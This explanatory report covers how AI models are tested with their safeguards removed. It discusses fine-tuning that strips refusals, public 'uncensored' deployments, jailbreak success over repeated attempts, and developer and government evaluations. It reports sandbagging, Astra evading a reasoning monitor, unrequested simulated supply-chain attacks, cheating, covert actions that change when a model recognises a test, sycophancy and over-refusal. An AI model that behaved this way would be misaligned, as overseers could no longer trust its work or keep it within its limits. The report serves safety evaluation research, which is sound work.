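Marginal risk is still useful for deciding where to focus effort. Tse and colleagues ask for the most intensive tests, outside audits and continued monitoring when an open-weight release exceeds the best closed models, and much lighter measures when it is well behind them. They would suspend a release that crosses one of their absolute limits, even if it adds little marginal risk.

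### Checking fine-tuning against known abilities

All this assumes that fine-tuning brings out most of what a model can do. Researchers can test this by hiding an ability in a model and seeing whether someone else can recover it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to answer like a much weaker model. They then tried to restore the good performance without the password.

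Training on good examples easily restored the hidden abilities. In programming and mathematics, a handful of worked answers restored most of the ability, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem also restored abilities that the researchers had locked separately, even under different passwords. When the researchers had no good examples but could tell a good answer from a bad one, reinforcement learning still often restored the abilities.

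The method worked less well for explaining errors in code, where the models stayed clearly below their true level. The models also recovered less of their ability when the worked answers were often wrong, no matter how many the researchers used. The researchers expect the same problem when a model's hidden skill exceeds the skill of the people writing the worked answers.

These results support OpenAI's method for skills that experts can demonstrate or a computer can grade, which include much of what OpenAI tested. The support is weaker for abilities beyond the testers' own. The models were also small, and people had hidden their skills with a simple trick. A model that underperformed for reasons of its own, as helpful-only Opus 4.5 did in the sandbagging test, might be harder to unlock. The locked models already had the skills, so the experiment can't show how much skill a well-funded attacker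 might add.

The comparison by Che and colleagues also supports the method. Fine-tuning nearly always recovered at least as much suppressed knowledge as input attacks did, so testing with input attacks alone would usually have made the suppression look more successful than it was. Tse and colleagues draw on this work when they call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release.

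Developers' own tests of such defences tend to overstate how well they work. Casper and colleagues find that papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred training steps. Most of these attacks use fine-tuning, although merging or compressing models can also weaken safeguards. Nobody has yet tested defences against the full range of changes a user could make, and a malicious fine-tuning study samples one important part of that range.

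### How the gap grows with size

FAR.AI, the research organisation that built the Safety Gap Toolkit, measured how much more dangerous Meta's Llama 3 models become without their safeguards, a difference called the safety gap. The models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on questions related to biological weapons rose from about 55 percent in the smallest model to about 85 percent in the largest. The released models typically complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95 percent.

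If stripping brought every model to 95 percent compliance, the smallest would score 0.95 × 0.55, or about 0.52, and the largest 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81. With 5 percent compliance, the same two models score about 0.03 and 0.04. Someone who tested only the released versions would therefore miss the large difference between the stripped ones. That difference is even larger after allowing for guessing, which alone would earn about 25 percent of the marks. The small model earns 40 percent of the remaining marks and the large one 80 percent.

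*The Safety Gap Toolkit* reports the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Two families are not enough to show that the pattern is general, and both had only ordinary refusal training, without defences designed to survive fine-tuning. One Llama model with 70 billion parameters also complied unusually often as released, so refusals do not reliably improve with size. The accuracy figures come from harmless multiple-choice questions, so they may overstate how well a model stripped of its safeguards would write out a dangerous procedure.

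The finding still matters for planning. A developer that doubles the size of its next open-weight model and sees no change in the refusal rate has learned almost nothing about what the model could do once someone removes its safeguards.

### Uncensored models in public use

Casper and colleagues report that there are thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They give no exact count, and a count would not show how many people use the models or for what. Many may be near-copies with few downloads.

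SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, which maps devices on the internet, spent 293 days looking for computers that offered a model to anyone who connected. They covered only Ollama, a program for running models at home or at work. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 such computers in 130 countries. At least 201 of them used a standard "uncensored" system prompt that explicitly removed the model's safety guardrails.

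That is about 0.1 percent of the computers, but the true share is higher because the researchers could count only visible prompts. According to a January 2026 Reuters report carried by Newsmax, they could see the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5 percent of those prompts could enable harmful activity. That category is much broader than "uncensored", so the two percentages are not comparable.

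Neither figure counts models without refusals. A model with strong refusal training may still refuse when a system prompt tells it to ignore its guardrails. A model retrained not to refuse needs no such prompt, so the survey could have missed it. The survey also missed every model that its owner had kept off the public internet, as a careful criminal would. People also use uncensored models for fiction or research, so finding one is not evidence of a crime.

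The survey is more informative about which kinds of models people run. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, found on 26 percent of the computers, followed by smaller models. Most of the models were compressed to fit on ordinary hardware. If the safety gap grows with model size, these models are far from the worst case. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which limits the most serious misuse mainly to well-resourced groups. Companies that rent out access to open-weight models could weaken that limit.

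Almost half of the computers offered models set up to use tools, for example to run code or call other programs, and many had no password or other check on who connected. A stranger can use such a machine at the owner's expense, and no company watches for abuse. When SentinelLABS tried to work out who was responsible for the computers, it could not classify the networks of 16 to 19 percent of them.

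### The lag behind closed models, and access for researchers

Open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by 6 to 12 months, according to estimates from 2024 and 2025 that Casper and colleagues cite. Those estimates are old for such a fast-moving field, and they concern general ability. The lag in biology or hacking could be longer or shorter, particularly if developers filter their training data.

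In July 2025, a few weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a commercial product, as High in biology. With a lag of 6 to 12 months, open-weight models would have reached the same level between January and July 2026. Nobody seems to have published a malicious fine-tuning study that tests whether they did.

The availability of uncensored models weakens the argument that researchers should be denied unrestricted models because they might misuse them. A dishonest researcher would gain at most the difference in capability between the model they were given and the best one that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. For an older or weaker commercial model, that difference may be zero. A company that refuses to give a university group a helpful-only version of such a model prevents little misuse, though it may have other reasons to refuse, such as protecting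 trade secrets.

The difference is positive for the strongest closed models, so the argument does not apply to them. A model that leads the open ones by 6 to 12 months may be able to do things that no public model can, and the existence of thousands of weaker models without safeguards does not make it less dangerous. The safety gap grows with model size, so carelessly granting access could do the most harm with the most capable models.

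The lag is also a reason to let trusted outsiders test closed models early. If open-weight developers catch up within a year, testing today's best closed model without its safeguards roughly forecasts what the public will be able to download. Governments and people who defend computer systems could use that time to prepare. Tests of open-weight models can't give the same warning, and they can't show how well the classifiers and account monitoring around a commercial model work.

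An open-weight model can also be tested early, before its developer publishes the parameters. Tse and colleagues recount that Z.AI held back the parameters of GLM-5.3 because of dual-use risks. Vetted security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions, and broader access through an API followed. Z.AI published the parameters only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

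## Estimating rare failures from a limited number of tests

Safety tests before release typically use hundreds or thousands of requests, while popular models process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A failure that happens once in 100,000 requests will probably not appear in a test of 1,000, but it will happen about 10,000 times in a billion.

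### What a clean run proves

Suppose a model fails at an unknown rate p, and testers make n independent requests. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with a clean run, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A test of 1,000 requests without a failure is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million requests. Testers would need about 3 million requests without a failure to rule out a rate above one in a million. For 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so the earlier example of the bounding argument needed about 4,600 failed attempts to get below 0.1 percent.

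Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for reviewing such trials, adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. The same question applies to AI tests. If a grader misses half of all harmful answers, finding none in 1,000 tests gives the same bound as finding none in 500 perfectly graded tests. The bound is an upper limit on the rate, not a best guess. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that when drug regulators use 3/n to assign frequencies, side effects that nobody saw in the trials can look more common than they are.

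Small tests give imprecise estimates even when they find failures. If a model completes a dangerous task in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. With 300 successes in 1,000 attempts, the interval would be about 27 to 33 percent. Long agent tasks are expensive to run, so testers often have to use small samples. Anthropic's influence campaign test, for example, used eight attempts at the hardest level.

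### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, an attacker has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. At 1 percent, the chance is about 60 percent after 90 attempts and 98 percent after 400, according to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). At 0.3 percent, the highest rate consistent with 1,000 tests that found no failures, an attacker would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding in 1,000 attempts.

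How much this matters depends on the price of an attempt, so OpenAI recommends that evaluators also consider the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $2 and works 1 percent of the time, a success costs $200 on average, which most serious attackers could afford. But the attacker also has to recognise the one successful answer among roughly a hundred, and the developer may suspend an account that keeps sending harmful requests.

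*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repeating requests to five small open-weight models, using Souly and colleagues' 313 forbidden requests and no jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6 percent of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 attempts at each request, 74 percent had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

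Grading errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. An AI model graded these answers, and if it had mislabeled one in every 10,000 safe answers as harmful, about 63 percent of the requests would have had at least one false success. But the same grader found far fewer harmful answers from Olmo, so such errors probably don't explain most of Llama's increase.

The formula can also mislead when an attack works better on some requests than on others. Suppose an attack works 20 percent of the time on half of a set of requests and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 10 percent, so the formula predicts that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed for practically every request, when in fact this will happen for only half of them.

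Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for these differences. They make n attempts at each request, estimate how the success rate varies between requests, and predict the result of a larger number of attempts, N:

share after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − share after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

Here "share" is the proportion of requests on which at least one attempt has succeeded, and α is small when many requests have a success rate close to zero. If the share is 40 percent after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, it should be about 76 percent after 1,000. In the experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a simpler method.

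Rankings can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that did worse on the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first but less safe after 1,000 attempts per request.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to predict failures that had not yet appeared in testing. Their method starts from a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it will produce the harmful behaviour. Two prompts may both be refused when tested once, even though one would produce the behaviour once in ten thousand attempts and the other once in a hundred million. Much of the danger comes from the riskiest prompts, and a larger set of prompts will usually contain riskier ones.

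For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The tenfold increase in prompts reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If every further tenfold increase does the same, the forecast probability is about 0.2 percent for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and about 1.7 percent for the riskiest of 100,000.

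The researchers convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). They expect the highest scores to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, allows three general shapes for the top end of a distribution. The straight line corresponds to one of them, so it is an assumption that needs testing.

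For the main tests, a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more. They compared their method with a log-normal one, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of focusing on the highest. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into ratios between the forecast and true values.

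| What they forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| The elicitation probability of the riskiest request | About 50-fold | About 250-fold |
| The share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a set level | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| The chance of at least one harmful output across all requests (forecast from 1,000) | About 20-fold | About 300-fold |

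A few very large errors raise the 50-fold average. For the riskiest request, 72 percent of the tail method's forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. The tail method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method. Underestimates are the more serious mistake because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but is a rough indicator of useful help. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a keyword. The average error was only about 1.5-fold, probably in part because the probabilities were larger and left less room for big ratios. The method also worked on propensities. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered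 multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would be a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking this would have been too expensive. A line fitted to ten points also depends heavily on which requests are in the test.

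### Newer methods, and one that uses an unsafe model

Measuring how often a prompt elicits a harmful answer by repeating it is slow, since a prompt that works once in 10,000 attempts needs tens of thousands of attempts for a good estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce the work by sampling from an altered, unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often. To correct for the alteration, they count a harmful answer as, for example, a thousandth of a success if the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write it. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain repetition.

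The unsafe model here is used to measure the released one, so the two don't have to behave the same way. But the method requires access to the model's parameters, which outsiders normally have only for open-weight models. Angell and colleagues tested the method on small models that answered single requests without reasoning first.

They also used their estimates to forecast the worst results on new requests, with good accuracy. This was an easier test than the one in Jones and colleagues' paper, because the new set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set and both consisted of rewordings of the same 309 requests.

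Other recent methods search for the inputs most likely to cause failures, then adjust their estimates to account for the search. Kim, Gu and Tiwari (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that models with nearly identical benchmark scores can have substantially different failure rates. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models produce extremely long answers from as few as 200 requests and without access to the models' internals. However, they drew their prompts from an artificial process and warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

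### Attackers who adapt and users who differ

All of these forecasts assume that future requests will resemble the test requests. Jones and colleagues' simulated attackers did not learn from their failures, but a real attacker who finds a wording that works will use it again and may share it. Small changes in wording can also have large effects. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword forbidden requests without trying to defeat any safeguards, and one rewording raised the probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent.

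An unrestricted model helps with this problem because testers can measure what an attacker would gain without predicting how the attacker will get past the safeguards. The calculation has two parts:

P(useful harmful help) = P(safeguards fail) × P(useful help if they fail)

Testing without safeguards estimates the last term, apart from any jailbreak tax. If the model has the ability, success is no longer rare in such a test, so a moderate sample is enough. With 40 successes in 100 attempts, the 95 percent interval is about 30 to 50 percent. This estimate remains useful even if attackers adapt so well that the safeguards nearly always fail. But to predict the number of successful attacks next month, a developer also needs to know how often the safeguards fail, which requires testing the safeguarded model.

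What ordinary users write may also differ from the test set. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses real conversations to deal with this. The researchers take conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. They count the bad replies to forecast how the new model will behave, then check the forecast after release. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases.

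When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the usual tests 54 percent. However, the simulation's forecasts of actual rates for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. One kind of deception was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 instead of 1.7, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the product's normal working conditions closely enough.

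Sample size also limits the simulation. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest including a larger share of risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards.

OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tested forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. Access to an unrestricted model would not make up for the lack of recent conversations, because it provides no information about what people will ask.

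### Attempts that are not independent

The formulas for clean runs and repeated attempts assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of failure. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) associates this assumption with a fixed system that resets completely between uses. For conversations, it lists more complex statistical models that allow for differences between groups and the effects of earlier events.

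Testers can make the same mistake by counting repetitions of a few prompts as if they were all different. If they try 50 prompts 20 times each and see no failures, they have made 1,000 attempts but sampled only 50 prompts. As many as 6 percent of all such prompts could still reliably defeat the safeguards. Removing the safeguards doesn't solve this problem, since a model's success on 50 similar tasks may reveal little about its success on others.

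### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, running more tests gives a more precise estimate of how often it fails in tests rather than in real use. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of the model's work came from tests or real use. The copies labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 percent of the real conversations. They labelled simulated conversations as tests at a rate close to that for real ones.

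A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 that provides evidence that recognition can change behaviour. When the researchers removed the parts of o3's reasoning that mentioned being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal all such awareness. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview found signs of it in the model's internal activity 6.5 percent of the time, but in its written reasoning only 0.8 percent.

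Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have helpful-only models, partly because these might show deceptive tendencies that safety training suppresses. It runs such evaluations itself, so it has an interest in wider access. The case for helpful-only models is weak for this purpose, because removing refusals doesn't make a test look more like real use, and helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged more than the ordinary version. Stronger methods are editing the model's reasoning, as in the o3 experiment, or suppressing the internal signals linked to recognising a test, as Anthropic has done. Both require more access than sending requests to a helpful-only model and reading its answers.

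## Tests of unrestricted models by developers and governments

Most of what the public knows about tests without safeguards comes from the system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI publish with each major model. A developer may test for one danger with a helpful-only version, for another with the filters off, and for a third with the finished model. Some of the versions tested are from earlier in training than the released model.

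### Which version developers test

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one model that Anthropic released in June 2026 under two sets of safeguards. Anthropic tested several snapshots of it, which are copies saved during training, and based its decisions on the release candidates and on how the results had changed during training. One snapshot was helpful-only. Experts used it to probe for help with chemical and biological weapons, as did participants in uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance. The automated tests related to novel weapons used the final Mythos 5 because they did not provoke refusals. In those tests, the model predicted how biological sequences would behave.

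The helpful-only snapshot was older than the released model. Anthropic did not compare the two directly, but expected them to be about equally capable in dangerous fields. If later training improved the model's biology skills, the experts rated a model that was weaker at biology than the released one. On a small fraction of the biology tasks, the snapshot also considered refusing or underperforming, though Anthropic thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

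Anthropic looks for such underperformance in transcripts. Its check on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by thezvi, covered two partly trained snapshots as well as the final and helpful-only versions. This method works only if a model that holds back leaves signs of it in the transcripts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a model will always do its best on a test. OpenAI told Astra, its most capable released model, to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. OpenAI then used a monitor that read the model's reasoning to look for deliberate mistakes. When OpenAI also told the models to evade detection, the monitor caught nearly all the deliberate mistakes by GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming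 on purpose. The experiment shows that Astra can hide deliberate mistakes when told to, but not whether it ever did so in its other tests.

OpenAI gives outside testers public or nearly finished models by default, and helpful-only ones when a test needs them. For GPT-5, it had organisations test cybersecurity and biosafety both with and without mitigations. For both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, expert panels tried out biological scenarios on helpful-only models and rated how much the model would help an expert like themselves. OpenAI included these ratings in its assessment for release. Experts are well placed to judge how much a model would help them, but to rate the help for a novice, they have to imagine what a beginner would misunderstand.

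### Mythos 5 and the threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second, for novel weapons, if it can do the work of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

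Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed the first threshold, although it could not be fully confident of this, and judged that it had not crossed the second. The second threshold depends on whether the model can replace a specialist, so speeding up a team that already has specialists is not enough to cross it. This judgment is therefore compatible with Anthropic's view that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

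The evidence fits that distinction fairly well. Biologists who tested the helpful-only snapshot said it made expert research faster and broader, and two of them rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better. A panel from the consultancy Deloitte reached similar conclusions. But Anthropic found the model weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. The company called the judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

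The result depends heavily on how Anthropic worded the threshold. Shortly before, the blogger thezvi had objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* that a change of wording made the threshold harder to cross. The earlier description covered models that could "significantly help threat actors" in general, while the new one covers only those that can substitute for scarce experts. The policy calls this change a revision, but the system card for Opus 4.8 called it a clarification. Under the earlier wording, Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5 would seem to put the model above the threshold. The narrower threshold is easier to test, since "significant" help is vague. But it exposes a weakness in Bowen and colleagues' suggestion that a company could publish only whether a model crossed a stated threshold, because a reader who learned only that Mythos 5 had not crossed it would have missed the more alarming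 finding.

The finding affected the release. Fable 5, the public version, came with new classifiers that block frontier biology research. Vetted users could apply to use the biological abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic also warned that a determined, sophisticated state might have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the parameters.

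At Anthropic, specialists write up the results, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the decision. The company may say less about whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching protections are already in place. This saves work when the answer would not change the protections, but it leaves outsiders with a poorer record of how capability is growing.

Helpful-only tests can also show a change in capability that refusals hide. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version remained well below the capability needed to run an influence campaign on its own. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, a model released later in 2026, scored close to the maximum on tests of such campaigns. The fully trained versions of both models refused. Mythos is a stronger line of models than Opus, and the tests may have differed, so the comparison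 can't show how fast this capability grew.

### Two ways of handling Astra's refusals in biology

OpenAI's High level in biology concerns help for novices. A model reaches the Critical level above it if it can either help experts develop highly dangerous new threats or do all the work without people.

For the High level, OpenAI gave four tests to Astra rather than to a helpful-only model, and calculated a second score that counted every refusal as a correct answer. The thresholds in the table come from the performance of human experts.

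| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Knowledge that comes from laboratory experience | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changed the outcome of the third test, which has 60 questions. The scores are equivalent to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or partial answers. Counting those 16 as correct gives 54 out of 60, or 90 percent. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from its scores, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent. Astra passes the threshold by either method, but it would fail if it did not know the answers it withheld.

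Counting refusals as correct is a cautious rule for deciding on safeguards, but a poor way to track progress, because a model trained to refuse more often will score higher even if its knowledge hasn't improved. OpenAI notes that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes most of the large jumps in score to safety training. Testing a helpful-only version of Astra would have measured its knowledge directly.

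OpenAI used an unrestricted model for the Critical level. The table compares it with the ordinary Astra on three tests that OpenAI built from unpublished laboratory data.

| What the model had to predict | Astra | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Which mammals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
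| How viruses that infect bacteria evolve (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Both versions scored well below all three thresholds. On a fourth test, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI therefore kept Astra at High.

Side-by-side scores like these are useful because developers often assume that a helpful-only version and the ordinary one are equally capable. Here the differences were small and went in both directions. However, the ordinary model was evidently willing to attempt these tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how the two would differ on tasks the ordinary one refuses. The thresholds are also provisional. OpenAI set them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that the tasks only indirectly measure the ability to design a pathogen.

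SecureBio tested the ordinary and helpful-only versions of Astra with the production classifiers off. In one test, an agent has to rebuild published biological AI models from the papers that describe them. The helpful-only Astra reached 83 percent of the published performance, compared with 69 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. The ordinary version got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on its virology questions. These results suggest that Astra improved more in biology than OpenAI's Critical tests show, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as Astra on two of those tests.

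### Astra and the Critical level for cybersecurity

OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about hacking. It rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

The main evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system in a laboratory. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. It broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual defences. Doing the same on the official release took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating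 system within 12 hours.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found a smaller but still large improvement, possibly because the targets or the effort behind each attempt differed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The public has to rely largely on OpenAI's account of the Critical finding, because the company is withholding product names and methods while the flaws may remain unpatched.

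The capability results shaped the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says these had to cover both attacks by people using the model and unauthorised action by the model itself. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring for both, and its leadership approved the launch after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group. The likelihood of unauthorised action by the model depends on its propensities, which a capability score does not measure.

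### Unrequested attacks in the UK institute's simulations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability under conditions meant to reflect what a capable human attacker could do. In one comparison of seven models, these conditions included switching off the developers' cyber classifiers. Such tests can reveal propensity as well as capability, because the model is free to hack things other than its assigned target.

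AISI tested whether Astra would, without being asked, attempt supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other programs depend on. It based the test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The targets of any supply-chain attack were outside the scope of the task. Other AI models simulated every response, so Astra could not reach a real system.

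According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release Astra with its cyber classifiers turned off completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's own summary also says Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models.

OpenAI had earlier published other figures from AISI's work. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent, when the instructions did not specify whether it could use the internet. It attacked in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. The 12 and 29.2 percent figures may come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting an attack, so comparing results within each set is safer than comparing them across sets.

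The drop from 60 attacks to 2 is the clearest sign that the test measures propensity. A sentence in the instructions can't have removed Astra's skill, so it must have changed how the model used it. Astra's reasoning also suggests this. In a subset of runs that were likely to go wrong, it always considered the limits of the task but often exceeded them. It frequently asked for permission, but sometimes carried on after receiving only automated messages.

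The test is weak evidence of whether the attacks would have worked on a real open-source project, because a simulated one may be easier to fool. The 29.2 percent figure is also not an estimate for ordinary customers, who use Astra with its classifiers and monitoring on and rarely give it impossible hacking challenges. The result is most relevant to people who run the model without those protections, including evaluators.

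In OpenAI's own test, by contrast, Astra had looked much safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave both models some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a forbidden shortcut, a separate system that they could attack to get the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system 55.4 percent of the time at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test without cyber safeguards too. It had trained Astra not to cheat on other tasks, and that training may have carried over to the planted shortcut but not to the open internet.

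Astra often suspected that AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in it. If Astra attacks only when it rightly believes that nothing is real, the result is much less worrying. AISI was still investigating this, and noted that in earlier incidents other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their task.

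Good results are also less convincing when a model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra for deception. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of Apollo's samples, depending on the reasoning effort, and Apollo did not consider its low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

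Models often break the rules in such tests. In July 2026, AISI reported that all the models it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, often without mentioning this in their reasoning.

### Two developers test each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for misaligned behaviour. Both companies relaxed some of the API filters that would have interfered with the tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models kept their refusal training.

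An automated auditor, a helpful-only version of Opus 4, did most of the testing by playing users and inventing situations. An ordinary model might have refused to play someone planning an attack. The auditor held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with each model and 250 longer ones, and another copy of Opus 4 scored them.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, including some about drugs, bombs and terrorist attacks, when the system prompt encouraged this. A simple direct request was usually enough, so testers hardly needed to jailbreak these models. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious, but o3 wrongly refused in about 4 percent of the conversations and Sonnet 4 in fewer than 1 percent. All the models except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

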